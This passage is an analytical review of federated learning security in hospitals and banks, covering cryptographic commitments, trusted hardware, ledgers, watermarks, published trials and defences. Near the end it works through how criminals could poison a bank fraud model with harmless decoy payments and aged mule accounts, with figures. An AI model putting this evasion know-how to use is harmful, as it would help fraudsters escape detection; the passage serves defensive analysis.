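On the CIFAR10 photographs, accuracy was around 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of participants were malicious. These results show that encryption didn't break the aggregation rules. But one of the two attacks was a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether the rules stopped it.

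The privacy claim has a more serious problem, because the commitments in PRoVEFL, as published, have no random part like the 20, 31 and 8 in the example above. Anyone can guess a parameter's value, compute the commitment and see whether it matches. If participants round their values to 24 binary digits, there are about 17 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Adding a random part would fix this, but the servers' checks would have to change too.

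The multiplier is the same for every participant in a round, so the servers can see not only the order of the differences but also that one is twice another, for example. The paper's privacy proof treats the decrypted values as uniformly random, but random values would not preserve the order that the system depends on. Krum also leaks one participant's update, whatever the encryption, because that update becomes the new shared model. A hospital that needs its updates to stay secret should not rely on this design until cryptographers have reviewed it.

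### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment avoids most of this overhead because nobody has to prove the calculation. The processor loads a program into a protected area of memory, which the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The processor then computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A participant checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published program, and sends its data only if the hashes match.

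The server can sort updates or run Krum as ordinary code inside the protected area. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR, a 2021 system that combines secrecy with robust aggregation in this way.

Google has used the method in production. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposed combining trusted hardware with open-source code so that outsiders could check the server's privacy protections. Later that year, *Federated Learning in Practice* still listed verifying those protections among the main unsolved problems. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) reported a working system, built on AMD and Intel processors, for collecting statistics from devices. Google's 2026 system for training its Android keyboard works on the same principle.

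Daly and colleagues explain that in the keyboard system, a service running in trusted hardware holds the keys to the phones' encrypted uploads. Each upload is cryptographically tied to a list of permitted programs, and the service releases keys only to programs on that list. By Google's own measurements, models now train faster and are more accurate than under the old system. Google also reports a smaller $\varepsilon$ that outsiders can verify.

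Training now runs on Google's servers, so attestation covers the training code as well as the aggregation. Hospitals could get the same coverage without uploading records if each one installed trusted hardware and attested to its own training. Swift, the interbank messaging network, has also turned to trusted hardware.

Everyone still has to trust the chip maker. If its signing keys leaked or its design had a flaw, a machine could report that it was running the approved program while running another. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that the guarantees are "subject to the correctness of" the processors. Researchers have published attacks on trusted hardware from both Intel and AMD, some of which require physical access to the machine. Physical attacks matter for a consortium because the server's operator has that access and is also the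 party the hardware is supposed to constrain. Members could reduce the risk by having a different organisation house the machine and by refusing attestations from processors without current security fixes.

Google has since added a second layer of protection for statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Google Research, May 2026) combines trusted hardware with cryptographic aggregation, so that privacy depends less on any single party. A flaw in the processor alone should therefore not expose one person's data.

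### Signed logs and ledgers

Proofs and attestations are useful to an auditor only if somebody keeps them. In a signed log, each entry carries its author's signature and the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A blockchain is such a log with copies held by many parties, so no single operator can rewrite it without detection. IEEE, the engineering standards body, has a guide to blockchain-based federated learning.

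Abed and colleagues replace the central server with a ledger. Before anyone reveals an update, every participant publishes a hash of its own update and the size of the change in each of the model's four layers. The previous block of the ledger determines which four to six participants will check each update. These validators compare the update's size and direction with those of the other updates they hold, then publish their votes and the numbers they based them on.

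Anyone can recompute the part of a vote that concerns size, so a validator who falsely rejects a rival for size can be caught. The direction test needs the updates themselves, which the validator must disclose only if the rejected participant challenges the vote. Identical hashes on the ledger also reveal when a participant submits someone else's update or repeats an old one, though a small alteration is enough to avoid that check.

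Penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. A participant whose published records contradict each other is permanently expelled. One whose update only looks unusual loses reputation and may be suspended for five rounds, or longer for repeat cases. This distinction is sensible because an honest hospital can have unusual patients but has no innocent reason to publish a hash that doesn't match its update.

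In tests, the system classified images of colon tissue, with the data divided unevenly among 20 simulated participants, four of them malicious. The table gives the share of malicious updates that the system excluded.

| Attack | Malicious updates excluded |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 93% |
| Reversed updates | 91% |
| Fang (optimised against an assumed aggregation rule) | 7.5% |
| Min-Max (kept within the honest updates' spread) | 5% |
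| A Little Is Enough | 0% |

The system caught the crude attacks but missed nearly all the subtle ones. Updates from the A Little Is Enough attack aligned with the reference direction much more closely than honest updates did, scoring an average of 0.69 against 0.23. With four attackers, the subtle attacks did little harm to accuracy. When ten attackers reversed their updates, the system rejected 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13%.

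Over five runs with 16 honest participants each, the protocol suspended 4 of the 80, while the two earlier ledger systems in the comparison excluded 25 and 42. The whole protocol added about 8% to the time for a round. Validators see their peers' updates in the clear, so hospitals worried about gradient inversion would need another safeguard.

### Tracing a leaked model

A log can show that a federation released a certain model, but every participant has a copy and could leak it. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. If each participant's copy has a different watermark, the model's owner can work out whose copy was leaked.

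TraMark, the method in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025), divides the model's parameters into a large region for the task and a small one for the watermark. The server averages the task region and leaves each participant's watermark region alone. The owner can later identify a leaked copy by sending it queries, without access to its parameters. ORNL, the American national laboratory that developed TraMark with Argonne, reports near-perfect tracing with no loss of accuracy. *EmbTracker* (2026) similarly marks language models through the numbers that represent words, and reports a negligible loss.

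Watermarks complicate the other checks. If every participant receives a slightly different model, they can't compare hashes to confirm that their models match, so the server would have to publish a separate hash of the task region. Watermarks that work through queries also resemble backdoors, since the model gives a prearranged response to chosen inputs, and participants have to trust the server not to hide a harmful backdoor in the same way. Watermarks are also weaker evidence in a dispute than they appear, because the server made all the marked copies and a leak from the server could look exactly like a leak from a hospital.

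### Valid proofs of bad models

Suppose the tenth hospital in the glucose example, which uses different units from the other nine, follows every procedure. It commits to its records before training, runs the approved program on trusted hardware and signs its update. The server proves that it averaged all ten updates correctly, and the consortium signs the hash of the finished model. All these claims are true, but the shared weight still ends at about 0.08, while the other nine hospitals needed a weight of 1.

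Abed and colleagues make the same criticism of FedPoP, which can confirm that a participant did the work but not whether the data was legitimate or corrupted. Signing each reading at the laboratory instrument would prevent later tampering, but it wouldn't correct the units. Readings of 148 milligrams per decilitre and 8.2 millimoles per litre represent the same amount of glucose, but the program would treat them as different amounts even if both had valid signatures. If somebody suspects the tenth hospital, an auditor can use the commitments to confirm that the records it hands over are the ones it trained on.

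## What threatens federated learning in hospitals?

In a hospital federation, an honest mistake, such as the glucose readings in the wrong units, is a more likely threat than sabotage. The participants are known institutions that have signed contracts, and a hospital that poisoned a shared cancer model would endanger its own patients. Published accounts of the three federations described below report no deliberate attacks on training, but one reports wrong labels.

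Hospitals often record the same thing differently. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are over 100 models of CT scanner in dentistry alone, whose images differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. Label quality varies too. A first-year trainee may label the images at one hospital, while several experienced people agree on each label at another.

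A deliberate attack would more plausibly come through a hospital's network than from its management. *SoK: Privacy-aware LLM in Healthcare* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats to medical language models and cites the WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service. An intruder could add fabricated records to the feeds that carry data between hospital systems, and the hospital would unknowingly train on them. Staff can also leak data by accident, for example when a nurse exports records for a shift handover or an engineer leaves names in a debugging log. The survey does not cover how often attacks happen.

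Anyone with that kind of access can copy patient records directly and doesn't need gradient inversion. Attacks on updates matter more when the attacker can't reach the records, for example when the attacker is the server's operator or another participant.

Patients in small groups are hard to keep anonymous. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about 3 in 100,000 people a year, so a hospital serving 200,000 people would see about six new cases annually. Someone who knew a patient's age and sex might pick out that patient's record even without a name. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which is about anal cancer, points out that genetic profiling is dividing common cancers into many rarer ones. More patients will therefore belong to small groups.

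Hatherley and colleagues add that membership inference is easier against sites with little training data. However, the attacker usually needs the record being tested. Someone who already has a patient's brain scan may learn little more from finding that it was in a glioblastoma study. The risk is greater for models trained on a few simple fields, such as age, postcode and test results, which an attacker could guess or look up.

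If the model is wrong, it harms patients, who can't see how it was trained and may not know that their records were used. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a man with a history of body dysmorphia who learns that his hospital used his data to train a model that rates patients' attractiveness after nose surgery. The hospital tells him it didn't need his consent because no data left the building. Keeping the data in place protects his privacy, but he still has no say in what the model is for.

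### The Federated Tumor Segmentation study

The largest of the three federations trained a model to outline glioblastomas on brain scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Only 49 of those sites, with 5,493 patients, trained the model together. Another 16 had contributed 231 cases to a public dataset, which joined the training as one extra participant. The researchers kept the remaining six sites, with 590 patients, out of training to test the model on their data.

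Every hospital prepared its scans with the same software, which aligned them and removed the skull and face. Specialists then corrected automatic outlines of the tumour. Each hospital set aside a fifth of its cases for testing. In each round, the hospitals made one pass through their training cases, and a server at the University of Pennsylvania combined the results by federated averaging. The researchers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42.

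They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline $A$ with the specialist's outline $B$:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. If the specialist marks 100 cubic millimetres, the model marks 80, and the two outlines share 72, the score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.8.

| Region | Score of the public model | Gain at participating hospitals | Gain at the six unseen sites |
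|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core, which surgeons target | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, including surrounding tissue | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The federation started from the public model, which had been trained on only 231 cases. If the gains are relative, the score for the tumour core rose to about 0.82 at participating hospitals. The paper's abstract gives the gain for the whole tumour as 23%, which matches neither figure in the results.

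Most of the improvement came early. A preliminary federation with 19 live sites and the public dataset used 2,471 cases, and more than doubling that number brought no significant further gain on scans from unseen sites. This matters for security as well as cost. Every extra hospital adds a network that an intruder could enter and a possible source of wrong labels, so a few carefully checked hospitals may be better than many unchecked ones.

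The researchers relied on a network of people who already trusted one another, and they verified participants through personal contact. They encrypted all connections and ran the server's calculations on Intel's trusted hardware. This protected the hospitals from the server's operator, but plain federated averaging did not protect the model from a malicious hospital.

### Wrong labels at Site 48

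The study's best-documented failure was at Site 48, which contributed 46 cases with wrong tumour outlines. The researchers watched the overall score during training and could correct errors that noticeably lowered it. Site 48's errors did not lower it noticeably, so the researchers found them only after training, when they looked for hospitals where the shared model scored unusually badly. A small sample of scans the site had shared contained similar errors.

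One small site is weak evidence for Pati and colleagues' broad conclusion that federated learning is robust to data quality problems. Site 48 held about 0.8% of the training cases, so it had little weight in the average. The four largest hospitals together held about a third of the data, giving each roughly ten times Site 48's weight. The same labelling error at one of them could have done much more damage. The researchers also concede that they don't know how much better the model would have been without the bad cases, and they mention stoppages caused by problems that did harm the shared model.

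The evidence against the site was also weaker than the statistics suggest. A fifth of 46 cases is only about nine scans. Pati and colleagues report a highly significant gap between Site 48 and the average, but their test treated the scores from 73 rounds as independent evidence, even though every round used the same scans.

### Newer cancer and health-record networks

The Cancer AI Alliance connects four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Dana-Farber lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its backers. The first projects use data from over a million patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research*. In March 2026 the alliance was testing its platform on eight pilot projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). It still had four members in April, according to The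 ASCO Post's *AI As Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*.

One pilot aims to predict which patients need early radiation to protect their bones from cancer that is spreading. Fred Hutch chooses the model's structure using its own data and sends it to the other three centres. Each centre trains on about 70% of its records and tests the combined model on the other 30%. These tests show how the model performs at each centre, but all four are specialist centres, and their patients may differ from those at a community hospital.

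In another pilot, AI agents turn a researcher's plain-language question into code, run it and interpret the result. In a demonstration using data from all four centres, the system drew a survival curve for patients on two lung cancer drugs. Such a curve steps down whenever a patient dies, so for a very small group it could reveal when individuals died. Secure aggregation of model updates would not prevent this, but a minimum group size for published results would help.

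The Nordic-Baltic network, FederatedHealth, is at an earlier stage, and Hatherley and colleagues still listed it as under way in 2025. In *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (2024), Chomutare, Babic and colleagues connected six sites in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia, two of them hospitals. They trained a model to find disease names in medical text, using a public dataset to test the system before using it with patient records. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, was 0.97 with two sites and 0.96 with six. It stayed at 0.97 when one of two sites held 90% of the data.

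These results show that the connections worked, but not that the network could handle different languages and record systems. The consortium was still working on a common data format. Chomutare and colleagues also write that every training job needs someone at each site who thoroughly understands the code, and that they couldn't always find the right expertise. A site without such a person has to trust the code it receives.

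The table compares the protections that the three networks document.

| Protection | Federated Tumor Segmentation | Cancer AI Alliance | Nordic-Baltic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identities | Strips scan headers, skull and face | Uses de-identified records behind each centre's firewall | Has its own tools for removing names from text |
| Hiding updates from the server's operator | Trusted hardware | None described by Fred Hutch | Software supports encrypted aggregation |
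| Limiting a bad update | None; plain federated averaging | None described by Fred Hutch | Software can apply a median rule |
| Limiting what the model reveals | None beyond removing identities | None described by Fred Hutch | Differential privacy |
| Checking data | Shared labelling guide; staff review scores | Tests on held-back records at each centre | Code of conduct makes each site responsible for accuracy |

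The last column partly describes what NVIDIA FLARE, the network's software, can do, and the consortium may not have switched on all of those features. The report's appendix is also inconsistent about robust aggregation. It lists the median among FLARE's features but later states that the software "does not explicitly reference resilient aggregation techniques".

America's National Cancer Institute (NCI) is building another network on FLARE. It tested connections with three cancer centres in 2025 and is now funding four to combine adapters, small add-ons that each centre trains for a larger model (NCI, 2026). Exchanging adapters transfers less data than exchanging whole models, but adapters can still leak training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* recovered images from adapter updates. NCI listed failure modes, data harmonisation and governance among the lessons for a talk in September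 2026.

### Attacks on medical models

Experiments show that medical models can fail badly under attack, though not always because of federation. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals that trained a model to classify images of colon tissue, organs and kidney cells. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital, calculated which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, and made those changes. The stronger attacks repeated this over ten steps.

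The altered images sharply reduced accuracy, and the repeated attacks did the most harm. Fime and colleagues conclude that the damage spreads from one hospital to the others through aggregation, but their design gives this only limited support. The hospitals trained only the final classification step, while the part that interprets images stayed fixed. OpenAI had already trained that part on 400 million captioned pictures, and Fime and colleagues blame it for the weakness they measured. A hospital that trained alone with the same fixed part would probably be vulnerable too. Federation does help the attacker by giving every participant the model's parameters, which she needs to calculate how to alter the images.

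Some of the attacks would also be easy to notice. The researchers counted a change as imperceptible if the altered image scored at least 0.85 for similarity to the original. The strongest attacks scored between 0.64 and 0.75. Medium-strength attacks met the threshold on images of colon tissue and organs but not kidney cells, and only the weakest attacks met it on all three.

Evidence on poisoned medical training data is more mixed. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a general review of federated learning, cites research in which averaging diluted false labels until they had little effect, much as seems to have happened at Site 48. It also cites attacks that caused misclassification rates of up to 56%. In the colon-tissue tests by Abed and colleagues, subtle attacks by four of 20 participants did little harm. Dilution depends on the bad site's share of the data, so a federation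 of three hospitals can't rely on it.

There is even less evidence that attackers can extract patient data, and the successful attacks that Valadi and colleagues mention depended on knowing what medical images look like. Removing faces from scans, as the tumour study did, limits the harm even if an attack succeeds, because nobody could recognise the patient from the recovered brain image.

### Does federation create a second black box?

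Hatherley and colleagues argue that federation makes medical AI a "double black box". Doctors already can't follow how a deep network reaches a prediction, and in a federation the developers also can't inspect or correct all the training data. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use the same phrase for the separate problem of vertical training.

The second kind of opacity mainly affects developers. A doctor who uses a commercial diagnostic tool rarely sees its training data, whether or not the developer pooled it. But a developer who uses federated learning needs each hospital's help to check the data. Hatherley and colleagues infer that federated learning makes it harder to detect poisoning, correct bias, explain errors and hold hospitals responsible for bad data.

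Hospitals can answer part of this argument by validating the model separately at each site. Hatherley and colleagues write that an error may be impossible to trace to the hospital responsible, but Pati and colleagues identified Site 48 from site-by-site scores. Hatherley and colleagues also write that studies of federated healthcare cannot provide any information about their training data. But hospitals can share patient totals without sharing records, and Pati and colleagues published the number of cases at each site, the patients' age range and sex ratio, and the makes of scanner.

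Hatherley and colleagues also go too far in arguing that federated learning rules out, by design, methods that explain a prediction by finding the training records that most influenced it. They say federated learning guarantees that nobody can infer anything about the data from the model, but their own discussion of membership inference shows why it does not. Each hospital could, in principle, run these methods on its own records and report the results, although the reports might reveal something about patients.

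Validation has limits that support the rest of Hatherley and colleagues' argument. It works poorly for small groups: if a model fails on 10% of a hospital's patients, there is a 39% chance that nine test cases will show no failure. It can miss backdoors, and it misses errors that every hospital shares. Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients receive weaker pain relief than white patients who report similar pain. A model that learned to recommend treatment from such records could score well at every site while repeating the disparity.

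A model that scores well at participating hospitals may perform poorly elsewhere. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports on a later challenge from the same tumour project and describes how models perform less well at unseen hospitals with different scanners and patients. Keeping some hospitals out of training, as Pati and colleagues did, tests for this better than holding back some patients at each participating hospital.

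### Which defences suit hospitals

Checking data before training helps most because it addresses the most likely fault. In the glucose example, a simple range check at the tenth hospital would have revealed the wrong units without exposing any patient's record. The people who label data also need clear instructions. In the tumour study, 96% of the sites surveyed considered the guide to preparing data essential. Pati and colleagues also recommend automatically alerting a hospital when the model scores unusually badly on its patients.

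Hospitals can guard against compromised networks by verifying one another's identity with certificates, reviewing the training code before running it and accepting only signed software releases. The tumour study's open-source software made such reviews easier. A cap on the size of each update would limit the damage from an intruder who got past these checks, and would require little computation.

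Protecting patients' privacy without losing accuracy is harder for small groups than for large ones. Secure aggregation or trusted hardware can hide the updates, but protecting patients in the finished model requires record-level differential privacy. This limits how much any one patient's record can change the model, so six patients with a rare disease can't change it much either. The noise that protects them may prevent the model from learning to recognise their disease. Tahera and colleagues recommend adjusting the noise to preserve accuracy on rare diseases, but any reduction in noise weakens the protection for those patients.

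Filters that discard unusual updates are poorly suited to hospitals. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, list many legitimate reasons why hospitals differ, including their scanners, staining methods, patients' ages and ethnic backgrounds, and specialisation in particular diseases. A filter may mistake any of these differences for an attack, as the median did with the children's hospital. The patients who lose out are often those for whom the federation was supposed to provide more data. Natural differences between participants can also hide real attacks, as in CollaPois, a backdoor attack cited in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*.

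Giving unusual hospitals more influence can also backfire. Hatherley and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to the sites where the model performs worst, so that it also works for their patients. Site 48 would have qualified for extra weight because its incorrect labels made the model appear to perform poorly there.

A low score or an unusual update should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone excludes the hospital or changes its weight. The hospital's own specialists could relabel a sample of scans using the shared guide, without seeing the original labels. If the new labels agree with the model, the old ones were probably wrong and the hospital can correct them. If the new labels match the old ones, the hospital probably has unusual patients, and the model needs to learn from more of them.

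## What threatens federated learning in banking?

Unlike patients, who have no reason to mislead a diagnostic model, some bank customers are criminals who want the bank's fraud model to miss them, and their payments help train it. The banks in a federation are also direct competitors. A threat model for banking therefore has to cover honest banks whose customers try to mislead the model, and banks that follow the protocol but want to know more about one another's business.

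Innovate UK's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022), written for a prize competition, lists the barriers to pooling payment data. Banks face privacy, competition and financial rules, may operate in different jurisdictions, and have commercial and ethical reasons to keep customer data from competitors. A rival could use membership inference to test whether a particular company banks with another member of the federation. The size of a bank's dataset is easier to learn, because in federated averaging each bank tells the server how many records it trained on. To avoid this, a bank can multiply its update by its record count and mask both the result and the count, so that the server learns only the federation's totals.

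Evidence of a single crime is often split between institutions. Suppose a customer of Bank A pays an account at Bank D, and the money passes through Banks B and C. Bank A knows the payer, and Bank D may know that the receiving account is under monitoring. Swift, the messaging network, has the payment instructions but not Bank A's or Bank D's account records. Criminals exploit such gaps with mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. One bank may flag a mule who still has active accounts at several others.

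Fraud labels are rare and often late. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, of which only 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. In practice, a payment usually counts as legitimate until somebody reports it, and victims may not realise for months that they were scammed.

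Because fraud is rare, an insider can also do a lot of damage by changing a few labels. One of the simulated banks had 1,077 frauds. If a quarter of them were of one type, an employee could erase that type from the bank's data by relabelling about 270 payments, or 0.13% of its records. Overall accuracy would barely change, since even a model that never flags fraud is right more than 99% of the time.

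### Swift's trials

On 15 September, Swift (2025) announced the results of two experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one, the institutions used privacy technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model to detect anomalous payments. Trained on ten million artificial transactions, the model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

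The announcement does not give the share of frauds that either model found, or the number of false alarms. Doubling could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The comparison also depends on which institution trained alone. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* reports that a large model trained on JPMorgan's own transactions improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's earlier models. A bank of that size may have less to gain from a federation than a small one.

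*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) described the planned architecture nine months before the results. At that point, 12 institutions were due to take part. Each round has four steps.

1. Swift sends each bank a copy of its anomaly detection model, which it has already trained.
2. Each bank trains the copy on its own past payments, including those it has labelled as fraud.
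3. The banks send their updates to a server that Swift manages. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, and secure aggregation combines the updates.
4. The banks receive the improved model and use it to monitor their own payments.

The hardware and the secure aggregation both protect banks from a curious server operator. Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates to the server, so Dave and Santhanagopalan are wrong to write that the server would learn only the historic fraud labels, without knowing whose they were. They describe no limit on a bad update and no check on the labels. The 2025 announcement does not specify which privacy technologies the finished trial used.

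Swift planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions, but it does not appear to have published results from that phase by early October 2026. Swift (2024) had also announced a pilot on customers' live traffic, but that was a separate test of its Payment Controls service. The federated model's published results therefore still come only from artificial payments.

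### Project AIKYA and its successor

J.P. Morgan and BNY ran a smaller experiment and published much more about it. In *Project AIKYA*, Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues describe two banks that each began with a model trained on one kind of anomaly. Bank 1's model was trained to detect payments made far from where the customer should be, and Bank 2's to detect large payments from very new accounts. Each bank had two artificial training sets of 25,000 payments and ten test sets of 2,500. Between 25% and 35% of the payments were anomalous, and the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the anomalies as normal to make the data more realistic.

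The model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the server combined the banks' versions by federated averaging. After the first round, both banks became worse at detecting both kinds of anomaly, because averaging had disrupted what each model had learned from its own bank's data and had not yet added much from the other's. The banks retrained on their own data between rounds, and by the fourth round the shared model detected both kinds well at both banks. A bank that had replaced its own model with the shared one after the first round would have been worse at detecting anomalies than if it had not joined.

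The banks also needed a common scale for their data, as the hospitals with different glucose units did. Upadhyay and colleagues describe setting such a scale securely as an open problem. They avoided it by preparing extra datasets, with both kinds of anomaly, solely to set the scale. Real banks might have to reveal something about their business to set one. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, the average payment was about $25,000 at one bank and $1.77 million at another, which would make it easy to guess which one served large companies.

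Project AIKYA relied on a permissioned network and trusted participants for protection. Its report refers to a "zero-trust environment" in the foreword but states elsewhere that the experiment used no privacy-enhancing technologies. Even secure aggregation would not have hidden the two banks' models from each other, because each bank could subtract its own model from the total to recover the other's.

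Roth and colleagues extended the work with Royal Bank of Canada, NVIDIA and the security company DeepTempo. They gave five simulated banks different mixtures of four fraud types, and no bank's training data included all four. The table gives the average F1 score.

| Training | Rounds | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 20 | 0.643 |
| Federated averaging | 20 | 0.903 |
| All data pooled | 20 | 0.925 |
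| Federated averaging | 100 | 0.920 |
| With differential privacy, ε = 50 | 100 | 0.889 |
| With differential privacy, ε = 10 | 100 | 0.879 |
| With differential privacy, ε = 1 | 100 | 0.791 |

The gap between 0.643 and 0.903 partly reflects how the researchers divided the data. A bank training alone was bound to do badly on fraud types it had never seen, and the fraud types that real banks see overlap more. J.P. Morgan's summary could mislead readers by saying that each institution trained on "its own data", because all the data was artificial.

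The privacy results are also weaker than they look, because a guarantee with ε = 10 rules out almost no leakage. Only the setting in the last row gives a strong guarantee, and it lowers F1 by about 0.13. The guarantee protects individual payments, so a company that makes thousands of them gets much less protection.

Roth and colleagues did not test poisoning and assumed that every bank was honest. They suggest adding secure aggregation to deal with that assumption, but secure aggregation does not stop poisoning.

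### The British-American prize challenges

The two governments had already run a competition on a broader privacy problem, which ended in 2023 and had a combined prize pool of $1.6 million, according to NIST. In the financial-crime track, one computer held artificial Swift messages and up to ten others held banks' account records, with flags such as "recently opened" or "frozen". Entrants had to train a model that scored each payment for signs of anomalies, without revealing either side's data to the other. They could not use trusted hardware, because the organisers wanted to compare all the entries on identical machines.

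Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* describes the American entries. The winners, from Rutgers University, encoded useful features of the banks' account data and added them to the payment records, so the messaging network could train the model itself. Visa Research, which won a special prize, reduced each account's flag to "normal" or "abnormal". The network computed one model update for each possibility, and a cryptographic protocol selected the right one without revealing the flag to the network. A third party added noise for differential privacy.

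Teams of researchers, called red teams, tried to break four of the seven complete American entries. They had full access to the code for two and a half weeks in February 2023 and tested the privacy claims both with and without a view of the system's inner workings. The judges used the results to choose the winners. The British contest had the same focus. UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* says the red teams' purpose was to confirm that sensitive data could not be reconstructed. The organisers supplied the payments and the labels, so the contest tested protection from curious rivals but not from criminal customers.

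Some of the winners considered a wider range of threats. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool list eavesdroppers, attackers who tamper with labels, and participants who plant backdoors or take the model without contributing. They say researchers lack a formal way to express these different assumptions about threats, which makes defences hard to compare. Mat Weldon of Britain's statistics office found it easier to design a new system than to attack one thoroughly, because each design is different and every part needs its own tests.

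Michael Fenton worked at Trūata, the company that won the British red-team prize. He says most of the systems his team observed had small design flaws that could expose data, typically because the designers had added privacy protections to older software. Banks have a lot of older software, so they risk the same flaws even if they choose sound cryptography.

### What artificial payments leave out

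Swift generated the competition's transaction data from simple mathematical distributions, and Innovate UK states that the data had none of the statistical properties of real Swift traffic. It was sensible to compare privacy methods this way, since every entry used the same data, but the results are weak evidence of how many real frauds a model would catch.

A model's alerts are also less reliable when fraud is rarer. Suppose a model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If 30% of payments are fraudulent, as in Project AIKYA, about 97% of its alerts are correct. If 0.5% are fraudulent, only about 31% of its alerts are correct, and investigators spend most of their time on innocent customers.

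Artificial criminals also don't adapt. *The evolution of fraud intelligence sharing* (Ciobanu, 2026) cites figures from NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software, indicating that 52% of fraud now comes from devices the bank recognises. A payment that a scam victim makes at home on her own phone would not come from a suspicious location, so Bank 1's original model would have no basis for flagging it.

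In the same figures, 38% of fraud attempts in 2025 went to payees that the sending institution had seen before, up from 28% in 2022. For commercial payments, the share rose from 35% to 58.5% in one year. The company concludes that criminals age mule accounts until they look legitimate, though some of the increase could have other causes, such as victims paying the same fraudster twice. For the second kind of anomaly in Project AIKYA, normal accounts were at least 12 weeks old and anomalous ones at most a few days old, so a mule account would look normal if criminals waited three months before moving stolen money through it.

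### Poisoning a model with ordinary payments

Criminals who use an account normally for three months produce three months of payments labelled legitimate. If the bank trains a model on those payments, the criminals have changed its training data without breaking into its systems. The records are accurate, because the payments took place and nobody lost money.

Suppose past data contains 100 payments with a certain pattern, such as money that arrives in a personal account and leaves within an hour. Forty were fraudulent, so the model gives the pattern a risk of 40%, and the bank investigates anything above 25%. Criminals then send 100 harmless payments with the same pattern between accounts they control. They can reuse the same money, so they spend little beyond fees, though they risk attracting attention.

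| Situation | Frauds in the data | Payments counted | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| 100 harmless payments added | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| No attack, but half the frauds still unreported | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Both | 20 | 200 | 10% |

These figures are only a guide, because a real network doesn't keep a separate count for each pattern. But they show why late labels help the attackers. Until a fraud is reported, it trains the model to treat the pattern as legitimate, just as a harmless decoy does.

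Federation can make the attack harder or more rewarding. If 13 equal banks had each seen the pattern 100 times, with 40 frauds each, criminals would need about 780 decoys to bring the combined risk down to 25%, compared with 60 at a bank training alone. If only one bank had seen the pattern, 60 would still be enough, and the misleading result would reach all 13. The main benefit Roth and colleagues found was that banks learned to detect fraud types missing from their own data, but banks without examples of a fraud type also have no evidence to outweigh the decoys.

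*Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how British fraudsters move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker controls when one institution tightens its own. In a federation, criminals could influence the shared model by opening accounts at the member that checks new customers least carefully.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in federations of institutions, but they measured the drop in overall accuracy, and a fraudster needs the model to miss only one kind of payment. The Actimize figures are not evidence that criminals are trying to influence training. Criminals may age accounts only to pass current checks, but the payments from those accounts enter the training data whatever the motive.

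### Defences for a federation of rivals

Most of the defences in earlier sections cannot stop this attack because they are designed to catch dishonest participants. A bank with decoys in its data still runs the right program on real records, so it would pass attestation. Its update would be a normal size because the decoys are a tiny part of its data. Robust aggregation could even make fraud detection worse. In a federation of 13, Krum can in theory tolerate five bad members, but a median could ignore a new fraud that only six members had seen.

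The more useful defences work inside each bank, before training. A bank can cap each customer's contribution rather than each payment's. If the 100 decoys came from five accounts and the bank counted at most two payments from each, they would add only 10 to the total, and the estimated risk would be 36%. Criminals could respond by opening more accounts, so the federation also needs a minimum standard for checking new customers. However, the cap also discards information about businesses that legitimately make many payments.

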